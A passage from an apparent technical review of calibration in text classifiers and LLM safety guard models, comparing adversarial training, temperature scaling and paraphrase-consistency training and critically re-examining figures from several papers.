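Very low confidence has a weaker effect. When a large temperature lowered mean confidence to 50.00007%, measured accuracy was 25.17% under PWWS. Under a test that changes letters, it was 32.18%, compared with 20.11% without rescaling.

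A developer can also create this illusion by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that Latorre and colleagues developed for images, produced a DeBERTa model with 99.97% mean confidence and 61.07% accuracy under the PWWS attack. Raina and colleagues traced the confidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every weight update. Replacing normalisation with gradient clipping lowered mean confidence to 97.16%.

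A likely reason is that texts the model already classifies correctly produce very small gradients, which normally have little influence compared with those from misclassified texts. Normalisation gives a batch of easy texts as much influence as a batch with mistakes, so the easy texts keep increasing the model's confidence. Adding normalisation to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, had the same effect.

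The remedy uses temperature scaling during evaluation:

1. Fit a temperature to clean validation texts.
2. Run the attack test on a copy of the classifier with that temperature.
3. Give the edited texts to the original classifier and measure its accuracy.

The table shows accuracy under PWWS with and without the remedy.

| Model | Mean confidence, clean | Accuracy under PWWS | The same after temperature scaling |
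|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08 | 20.42 | 20.46 |
| Ordinary, rescaled to extreme confidence | 99.98 | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 99.96 | 53.03 | 21.36 |
| PGD | 97.56 | 26.70 | 26.74 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 99.96 | 64.45 | 25.20 |
| DDi-AT | 99.97 | 61.07 | 23.08 |

PGD's gain of about 6 points was real, since temperature scaling didn't reduce it. Scaling did remove nearly all of DDi-AT's apparent gain of 41 points.

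The remedy failed for the model with 50% confidence, which still scored 27.58%. Raina and colleagues suggest that an underconfident model has a narrower range of suitable temperatures, which makes one harder to find. In their results, mean confidence after the fit was 50.00004%, so the fit had hardly worked. A slower search for the temperature that gives the lowest accuracy on attacked validation texts reduced the score to 20.86%.

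Reusing texts edited to fool another model is a poor substitute for temperature scaling. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT on reviews that PWWS had edited to fool the ordinary model, and it classified 50% correctly. It classified only 23% correctly when the edits were found using a temperature-scaled copy of itself.

The remedy corrects the test but doesn't calibrate the classifier on attacked text. For the model with extreme confidence, the fitted temperature lowered mean confidence on clean reviews to 90.36%, within 1.4 points of its accuracy. On attacked reviews, mean confidence was still 75.88%, 55 points above the accuracy of about 20%.

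Rescaling also raised measured robustness for RoBERTa, from 21% to 59%, and for BERT, from 21% to 53%. But the effect of PGD training varied by dataset. On tweets sorted into six emotions, it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 11.80% to 9.95%. On AG News, it raised accuracy from 42.25% to 59.58%, though these figures come from the test without temperature scaling.

### A high temperature during training

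Raina and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by a large temperature during training, which means the logits must be much further apart to give the same probability. With two classes and $T = 200$, a probability of 95% requires a difference of 589 between the logits, compared with 2.9 at $T = 1$. If a developer then removes the temperature, the finished model gives nearly all its predictions a probability close to 1, so it needs another temperature for use as well as for testing.

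On Rotten Tomatoes, training at $T = 200$ with normalised gradients raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 21.36% to 31.49%, measured with temperature scaling at test time. Clean accuracy fell by 1 point. Without test-time scaling, the measured accuracy under attack would have been 61.01%, so about three quarters of the apparent gain was not real.

Combining the high temperature with adversarial training gave no clear benefit. PGD scored 31.46%, and three other adversarial methods scored between 29.96% and 31.43%, all slightly below ordinary training at the same temperature.

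The best temperature differed between datasets, and some temperatures did harm.

| Dataset | Accuracy under PWWS at $T = 1$ | At a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 21.36 | 31.49 at $T = 200$ |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 19.79 | 17.38 at $T = 10$, 22.54 at $T = 50$ |
| MRPC | 28.63 | 32.75 at $T = 10$, 24.63 at $T = 50$ |
| AG News, full training set | 43.00 | 37.58 at $T = 20$ |
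| AG News, 10,000 training texts | 42.08 | 50.42 at $T = 10$ |

Raina and colleagues suggest that the larger distance between logits makes it harder for an edit to change the prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by 200 widens the distances but also multiplies the effect of every edit by 200, so the same edits would still change the prediction. A high temperature must also change what the model learns. These experiments measured accuracy on attacked text, so they don't show whether the method improves calibration on that text.

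### Calibration error across many datasets

Kim and colleagues measured calibration error directly and compared many training methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 for sentiment and on MNLI for inference, and averaged ECE over 11 sentiment datasets and 18 inference datasets. Some of these datasets contained unedited text from other sources, and others were built to fool classifiers.

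The simplest adversarial method in the study, AdvEmbed, alters embeddings to raise the loss. Its training loss also includes a consistency term, which penalises differences between the outputs for the original and altered embeddings. Any change in ECE could therefore come from the consistency term, the adversarial examples or both. ROAST, the researchers' own method, adds selective updating, which uses gradients to estimate which weights matter most to the task and mostly updates those, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

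The average ECE for sentiment fell from 7.11 points with ordinary training to 5.51 with AdvEmbed and 5.45 with ROAST. The results are less favourable when averaged by type of dataset. The unedited sets contain reviews from Yelp, Amazon and IMDb, lines of poetry, and IMDb reviews that people rewrote to reverse the sentiment.

| Training | SST-2 | Five shifted sets | Five adversarial sets | All 11 |
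|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.80 | 5.01 | 9.87 | 7.11 |
| AdvEmbed | 3.27 | 4.67 | 6.79 | 5.51 |
| FreeLB | 3.63 | 5.30 | 8.26 | 6.49 |
| SMART | 4.30 | 6.70 | 6.34 | 6.32 |
| RIFT | 4.40 | 6.87 | 7.31 | 6.85 |
| ROAST | 3.50 | 5.99 | 5.30 | 5.45 |
| HiddenCut | 3.10 | 6.16 | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Weight consolidation | 2.50 | 4.78 | 5.74 | 5.01 |
| LP-FT | 3.83 | 3.43 | 4.71 | 4.05 |

(The rewritten IMDb reviews are the one exception to "unedited", but their authors weren't trying to fool a classifier.)

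The five methods in the rows from AdvEmbed to ROAST use adversarial training. All five reduced ECE on the adversarial sets, but on the shifted sets four of them had a higher ECE than ordinary training. The overall average combines both kinds of test set, so a developer would learn little from it about calibration on, for example, reviews from a new website.

One dataset accounts for 60% of AdvEmbed's overall reduction in ECE. It consists of reviews that TextFooler edited to fool an ordinarily trained RoBERTa, so it is especially hard for the ordinary model. On this dataset, AdvEmbed raised accuracy from 46% to 61% and lowered ECE from 19.73 to 9.10. Across the other ten datasets, average ECE fell only from 5.84 to 5.15.

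The methods in the last three rows of the table use no adversarial examples, yet they did at least as well overall as those that do. HiddenCut removes random stretches of the model's internal features during training, and its ECE was almost the same as AdvEmbed's. Weight consolidation penalises movement away from the pretrained weights. LP-FT trains the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, and had the lowest ECE. These results agree with He and colleagues' finding that preserving pretrained features can improve calibration. In a separate test, selective updating without adversarial examples brought ECE down to 5.65, close to AdvEmbed's 5.51.

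The higher ECE on the shifted sets may reflect underconfidence rather than overconfidence. On Yelp, SMART misclassified 3.77% of reviews but had an ECE of 7.73, so at least 3.96 points came from underconfidence. For the ordinary model, the figure was at least 1.7 points. Adversarial training may therefore have made some models underconfident on easy text, as it did with images.

However, the classifiers in this study have unusually low confidence overall. On the TextFooler reviews, the ordinary model's accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence of at most 66%, compared with 86% for DeBERTa on attacked text in Raina and colleagues' experiments. The models, datasets and tests differ, but a gap of at least 20 percentage points is large for two ordinarily trained classifiers. Comparisons within either study are therefore safer than comparisons between them.

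AdvEmbed hardly changed RoBERTa's average ECE on the inference task. Kim and colleagues also applied it to five other models of similar size, using the settings they had chosen for RoBERTa.

| Model | Sentiment, ordinary | Sentiment, AdvEmbed | Inference, ordinary | Inference, AdvEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.21 | 9.46 | 23.03 | 18.50 |
| RoBERTa | 7.11 | 5.51 | 12.64 | 12.48 |
| ALBERT | 8.71 | 5.88 | 10.25 | 10.92 |
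| XLNet | 6.57 | 7.56 | 14.04 | 12.69 |
| ELECTRA | 4.92 | 5.20 | 13.87 | 12.96 |
| DeBERTa | 6.63 | 6.08 | 15.87 | 13.29 |

ECE fell in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the changes were smaller than the variation between training runs. For example, DeBERTa's ordinary ECE on inference had a standard deviation of 7.81 over three runs. ROAST lowered ECE more consistently, in ten of the twelve. Adversarial training on embeddings can improve average calibration, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

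### Sensitivity and uncertainty

Neither study trained a model to become less confident where small edits change its output. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a score for this mismatch:

$$\mathrm{SUA}(x) = S(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

The sensitivity $S(x)$ is the average distance between the model's probabilities for a text and for meaning-preserving edits of it. The entropy $H(x)$ measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of entropy relative to sensitivity. A high score means the output changes a lot under small edits even though the model puts most of its probability on one answer. An auditor can calculate the score without labels. Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a training method that rewards consistent outputs and discourages high scores.

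They claim that a high average score within confidence bins guarantees a minimum calibration error, apart from an allowance for bin width and estimation noise. A simple case casts doubt on this. Suppose a two-class classifier has 95% confidence in every label and is right on 95% of clean texts, but half of all paraphrases reverse its probabilities. Its calibration error on clean text is zero. Each reversal has a total variation distance of 0.90, so average sensitivity is 0.45. Subtracting the entropy of 0.20, with $\lambda = 1$, gives a score of 0.25. The claimed minimum would therefore be positive unless the allowance were at least 0.25, and it should not need to be that large with narrow bins and a large sample.

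Their argument that a low score limits worst-case risk also has a gap. The proof derives an upper limit from the largest change that any permitted edit causes, then replaces that change with the average change. The resulting limit may be too low, because one rare edit can do far more damage than the average.

The score has the same weakness as the attack tests, because rescaling can change it without changing any prediction. As the temperature rises, sensitivity approaches zero and entropy approaches its maximum, so the score becomes strongly negative. A classifier that changes its label on half of all paraphrases could therefore appear suitably cautious. Anyone using the score to compare training methods would need to calibrate each classifier on clean text first and report how often edits change the label.

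## Experiments on training with paraphrases

Consistency training teaches a classifier to give the same output for texts with the same meaning. Unlike adversarial training, it uses ordinary rewordings. Pinneri and Louizos applied it to six guard models: LLaMA Guard from Meta (1 and 8 billion weights), Granite Guardian from IBM (2 and 8 billion) and ShieldGemma from Google (2 and 9 billion). Each reads a chatbot's response and gives the probability that it is safe. The goal was consistent labels, but they also report that the training cut calibration error by up to 40%.

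### One target for each set of paraphrases

The procedure needs no safety labels. Qwen 1.5, a language model with 4 billion weights, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech, and reworded each answer several times. The same model then judged which rewordings kept the meaning, and Pinneri and Louizos discarded the others. The guard model scores every version in a set, the procedure computes one target score $\hat p$ from those scores, and training pulls each score $p_i$ towards it:

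$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat p|$$

Only small LoRA adapters change, over four passes through the data.

This loss does not reward correct labels, so a guard model that scored every text at 0.9 would have a loss of zero. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies consistency training to yes/no questions about medical images, adds cross-entropy on the correct answer to prevent such collapse. Pinneri and Louizos rely instead on the choice of target, for which they compared the mean of the scores, the median, and their own "skew-aware" rule.

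The skew-aware rule converts the scores to logits and computes Bowley's skewness from the quartiles:

$$\frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

The result is positive when a few versions score much higher than the rest, and the target is then a low percentile, such as the 25th. When a few versions score much lower than the rest, the target is about the 75th percentile. When the scores are roughly symmetric, it is about the 40th. The table applies these three rules to two invented sets of five versions.

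| Scores | Mean | Median | Skewness | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.40 | +0.79 | 0.35 |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.79 | 0.65 |

In the first set, three of the five versions score as unsafe, but two high scores lift the mean above 0.5, so training towards the mean would lead the guard model to classify all five as safe. The skew-aware target stays unsafe, like the majority. Pinneri and Louizos call their rule conservative, but it isn't always. If the second set were a harmful response that most rewordings happened to disguise, the rule would train the model to classify all five versions as safe.

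The mean target often gave the fewest label changes, partly because it pushed scores up, and some models no longer scored anything below 0.25. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human safety labels, fell by about 1% of its starting value with the mean or the median and rose by about 2.5% with the skew-aware rule.

### Label flips

Pinneri and Louizos count a response as flipped if at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original. They computed the flip rate separately for original responses with low, medium and high safety scores. The average of the three rates fell from 36.1% to 14.9% with the skew-aware target.

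This average gives equal weight to groups of very different sizes. Granite Guardian 8B had a flip rate of 0.06% in the high group, which requires at least 1,500 responses. In the low group, the 2B version's rate was 35.71%, which is 5 out of 14 or an equivalent fraction.

Splitting the responses at 0.5 gives a less favourable result. Flips became rarer in all six models among responses that the model labelled unsafe in their original wording, but more common in five among those it labelled safe. For LLaMA Guard 8B, the flip rate fell from 59.1% to 50.0% among responses labelled unsafe and rose from 0.5% to 1.6% among those labelled safe. If fewer than about one in ten responses were labelled unsafe both before and after training, the model's total number of flips went up.

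Accuracy on BeaverTails did improve. It rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five models and fell by 0.1 in Granite Guardian 2B.

### Calibration error before and after

The table gives ECE on BeaverTails for the untrained models and for two of the three targets.

| Model | Before | Mean target | Skew-aware target | Change with skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.2829 | 0.2616 | 0.1852 | −35% |
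| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.2555 | 0.2293 | 0.1832 | −28% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.0467 | 0.1366 | 0.0889 | +90% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.0866 | 0.1007 | 0.1266 | +46% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.4830 | 0.4437 | 0.4232 | −12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.4832 | 0.4643 | 0.4444 | −8% |
| Average | 0.2730 | 0.2727 | 0.2419 | −11% |

The largest fall in the paper's results is 35%, not the headline figure of 40%. For Granite Guardian, ECE nearly doubled in the 2B version and rose by almost half in the 8B version, and F1 improved only in the 8B version. Pinneri and Louizos nevertheless write that the training maintained the model's good calibration while improving its F1 score, though they acknowledge later in their appendix that its ECE went up.

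They interpret these results as showing a fundamental connection between consistency and calibration. The mean target is evidence against that, because it was often the best at preventing flips but left average ECE unchanged. The median target raised average ECE to 0.2871. Making the scores agree wasn't enough to improve calibration, and the improvement in the LLaMA Guard models seems to depend on the value of the target.

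A fall in confidence would explain most of the pattern. If LLaMA Guard 1B was overconfident at every confidence level before and after training, its mean confidence fell from about 97% to 90%. Its accuracy rose by about 3 points, so roughly two thirds of the improvement in ECE came from lower confidence. The same drop in confidence would harm a classifier that was already well calibrated, as Granite Guardian was.

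### What the fitted temperatures reveal

Pinneri and Louizos fitted a temperature to each model before and after training with the skew-aware target, and these temperatures can be used to check this explanation. A fitted $T$ above 1 is a sign of overconfidence, and one below 1 of underconfidence.

| Model | $T$ before | $T$ after | ECE before | ECE before, scaled | ECE after | ECE after, scaled |
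|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 5.00 | 2.82 | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 5.00 | 3.22 | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

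(The unscaled errors differ slightly from those in the previous table, probably because the two come from separate evaluations.)

After training, both Granite Guardian models had temperatures below 1, so they had become underconfident, as some image classifiers did after adversarial training. Scaling with $T = 0.57$ raises a confidence of 70% to 82%. The LLaMA Guard models' temperatures also fell, but only to about 3, so they were still overconfident.

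ShieldGemma's temperature was exactly 5.0 before and after training, and both untrained LLaMA Guard models had the same value. Pinneri and Louizos describe 5.0 as the maximum, so the search probably stopped at its upper limit in all four cases. Temperature scaling would probably have worked better without the limit.

This matters for the paper's claim that paraphrase training rivals temperature scaling. Even with the limit, temperature scaling alone lowered average ECE to 0.201, compared with 0.243 for paraphrase training alone. Training has the advantage of needing no labelled texts.

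Using both gave an average error of 0.135 and the lowest error in five of the six models; Granite Guardian 2B was best calibrated with neither. For ShieldGemma, some of the extra gain may come from a further drop in confidence that a higher temperature could also have produced. Untrained ShieldGemma 2B classified only 48% of responses correctly, so a temperature high enough to give every response about 50% confidence would lower its ECE to around 0.02 without improving its labels.

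ShieldGemma's accuracy is suspicious. Together with an F1 score of 0.62, it fits a classifier that labels nearly every response safe, if the F1 score is for the "safe" class. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) also tested ShieldGemma on BeaverTails in *Safety Reconstructed*. The 2B version had an F1 score of only 0.25 for detecting unsafe responses, but the 9B version reached 0.69, which a classifier that labels nearly everything safe couldn't do. Pinneri and Louizos may therefore have used the 9B version in a way that didn't suit it, and its small improvement in ECE means little.

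Pinneri and Louizos also argue that better calibration makes labels more consistent across paraphrases, because temperature scaling made flips rarer. In ShieldGemma's middle group of scores, the flip rate fell from about 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling can't change a label at a threshold of 0.5, so it can't prevent a flip. The rate fell because scaling moved confident, usually stable responses into the middle group. At $T = 5$, for example, a safety score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. They explain this in their appendix and confirm that the flip rates on either side of 0.5 didn't change.

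### No calibration test on the paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos measured flips on paraphrases but measured ECE only on BeaverTails, an ordinary benchmark of unedited responses. This is the study's main weakness, because the results don't show whether training makes a guard model better calibrated on reworded text. Fewer flips don't show this either, since a consistent classifier can still be miscalibrated.

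A direct test would need people to label the original ToxiGen responses, so that the researchers could compare confidence with accuracy on both versions, before and after training.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested unfamiliar styles by having responses rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk, but again reported only flip rates. Most of these rates improved. For responses with a high safety score, however, flips became more common in three of the six models, and Granite Guardian 8B's rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

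Another concern is whether the paraphrases preserve meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people rated from 0 to 5 for similarity. The main text reports a precision of over 90% on highly similar pairs. But at the working cut-off, a rating of 4, the appendix reports 64%, because 108 of the 301 pairs the judge accepted had lower ratings. Precision exceeds 90% only if a rating of 3 also counts as the same meaning, or if the filter keeps only the judge's most confident answers, in which case it finds fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases.

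Probably more than 64% of the paraphrases in the training data were faithful. Only a quarter of the STS-B pairs had a rating of 4 or more, whereas every candidate in the training data was an attempt at a paraphrase. On STS-B, the judge accepted 57% of the pairs with the same meaning and 27% of the near misses (pairs rated from 3 up to 4). If 80% of Qwen's rewordings were faithful and the rest were near misses, about 89% of the accepted ones would be faithful. This is only an estimate, and it doesn't account for the same model having written and judged the paraphrases, so the model may have missed its own mistakes.

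Training on a false paraphrase teaches the guard model to ignore a difference in meaning that should affect the label. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in." with "Prevent any unauthorized access." The second sentence allows people in if they have permission. Before training, LLaMA Guard 8B gave the two sentences safety scores of 0.21 and 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so the model labelled both unsafe. Training brought the scores closer together, but the original label for the second sentence was arguably better.

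### Consistency training with labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetiJev*, combined a consistency term with ordinary labels. Their classifiers choose among fixed answers to questions about eye patients, such as how urgent a case is. For each question, the procedure keeps a running average $\bar p$ of the classifier's own earlier predictions for the original and reworded descriptions of the patient. It penalises the distance of the current prediction $p$ from that average:

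$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p)$$

This term has half the weight of the cross-entropy. Giving the same answer to every question would now result in a high loss, because the labels differ between questions.

One experiment trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters, adding the parts of the loss one at a time, and tested it on 4,625 questions based on clinical rules absent from its training data.

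| Training loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on labels | 77.8% | 0.186 |
| + probabilities from a larger teacher model | 79.7% | 0.045 |
| + paraphrase consistency | 80.3% | 0.036 |
| + a term for ordered answers | 80.3% | 0.033 |

Nearly all of the reduction in ECE came from the teacher's probabilities, which act like label smoothing that varies by question, as in Xie and colleagues' method. Paraphrase consistency lowered ECE by a further 0.009, and if the model was overconfident, the 0.6-point rise in accuracy would account for 0.006 of that. Adding the consistency term first, without a teacher, might have lowered ECE more, since there was more error to remove. The shift here is a change of subject matter, so the table doesn't measure calibration on reworded descriptions.

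Consistency training does not always make predictions more consistent. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) tested it on classifiers that sort user requests by intent. The classifiers were trained with SetFit, which already teaches them to give texts of the same class similar vectors. On MASSIVE, a standard set of requests, the share of consistent predictions fell from 89.4% to 89.0%. On a second dataset it fell from 66.5% to 58.8%, though accuracy there was only about 22% with or without consistency training. The edits included swapped and deleted words, which may have damaged some texts. The experiment measured consistency and accuracy but not calibration.

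### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar text

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence on guard models under shift. They tested nine models without retraining them and calculated ECE with 15 bins. They excluded ShieldGemma because it checks a text against only one safety policy at a time. Even on ordinary benchmarks, average ECE ranged from 14 to 29 points for users' prompts and from 11 to 28 for chatbots' responses.

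They also used jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a chatbot's safety rules. The table compares these with plain harmful requests from the same benchmark, HarmBench. The two sets don't match request by request. Aegis is Nvidia's version of LLaMA Guard, and WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Guard model | ECE, plain requests | ECE, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
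| LLaMA Guard 1 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 |
| Aegis, defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 |
| Aegis, permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 |
| Average | 37.2 | 50.8 |

(The published average for jailbreaks is 54.0, which leaves out WildGuard.)

LLaMA Guard 3 is the clearest case of good calibration that did not carry over. However, its 37-point rise, like the results of the attack tests on film reviews, cannot be used to estimate the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

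Liu and colleagues single out WildGuard because its F1 score on the jailbreaks was 92.8% despite an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 score allows at most 13.4% wrong labels, whatever the mix of classes. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that WildGuard is over 90% confident in most of its predictions on another dataset. Either its confidence dropped sharply on jailbreaks, or one of the two figures is wrong.

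Changing the chatbot that writes the responses is a milder shift. LLaMA Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8 points on 62 responses from Qwen and 39.4 points on 33 responses from Zephyr. With so few responses, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy an ECE of about 12 points on the Qwen set and 16 on the Zephyr set, assuming its predictions were spread evenly over the eight bins that a two-class classifier can use. This noise is too small to explain the whole difference, but it makes the exact ranking of chatbots unreliable.

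Temperature scaling again helped mainly on the data the researchers had fitted it to. They chose each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and applied it everywhere. For LLaMA Guard 1, ECE fell from 20.5 to 9.4 on XSTest, but only from 29.8 to 29.1 on average over the other six prompt datasets. On jailbreaks, ECE fell from 69.3 to 65.6.

Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled texts, did better on jailbreaks and cut the average ECE of the six models from 50.8 to 43.9. It feeds the guard model an empty input and divides the model's later probabilities by the ones obtained for that input. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199. This helps when nearly every prompt is harmful, but on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe, it raised WildGuard's ECE from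 33.8 to 58.7. The improvement on jailbreaks is therefore due more to the mix of labels than to better estimates of uncertainty.

Changing how a classifier is trained may improve calibration more than correcting its outputs afterwards. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and measures how well a language model can restore them when told that the text is safe and when told that it is unsafe. It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the logit. On benchmarks absent from its training data, its average ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, an ordinary guard model with similar accuracy. The two also differ in their pretrained models and training data, so the method may not explain the whole difference in ECE.

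A second model can also estimate whether a guard model's label is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained several such checkers and tested them on 13 datasets held out from training. The best pairing of checker and guard model still had an average ECE of 0.206, so the checkers, like the guard models, were poorly calibrated on new datasets.
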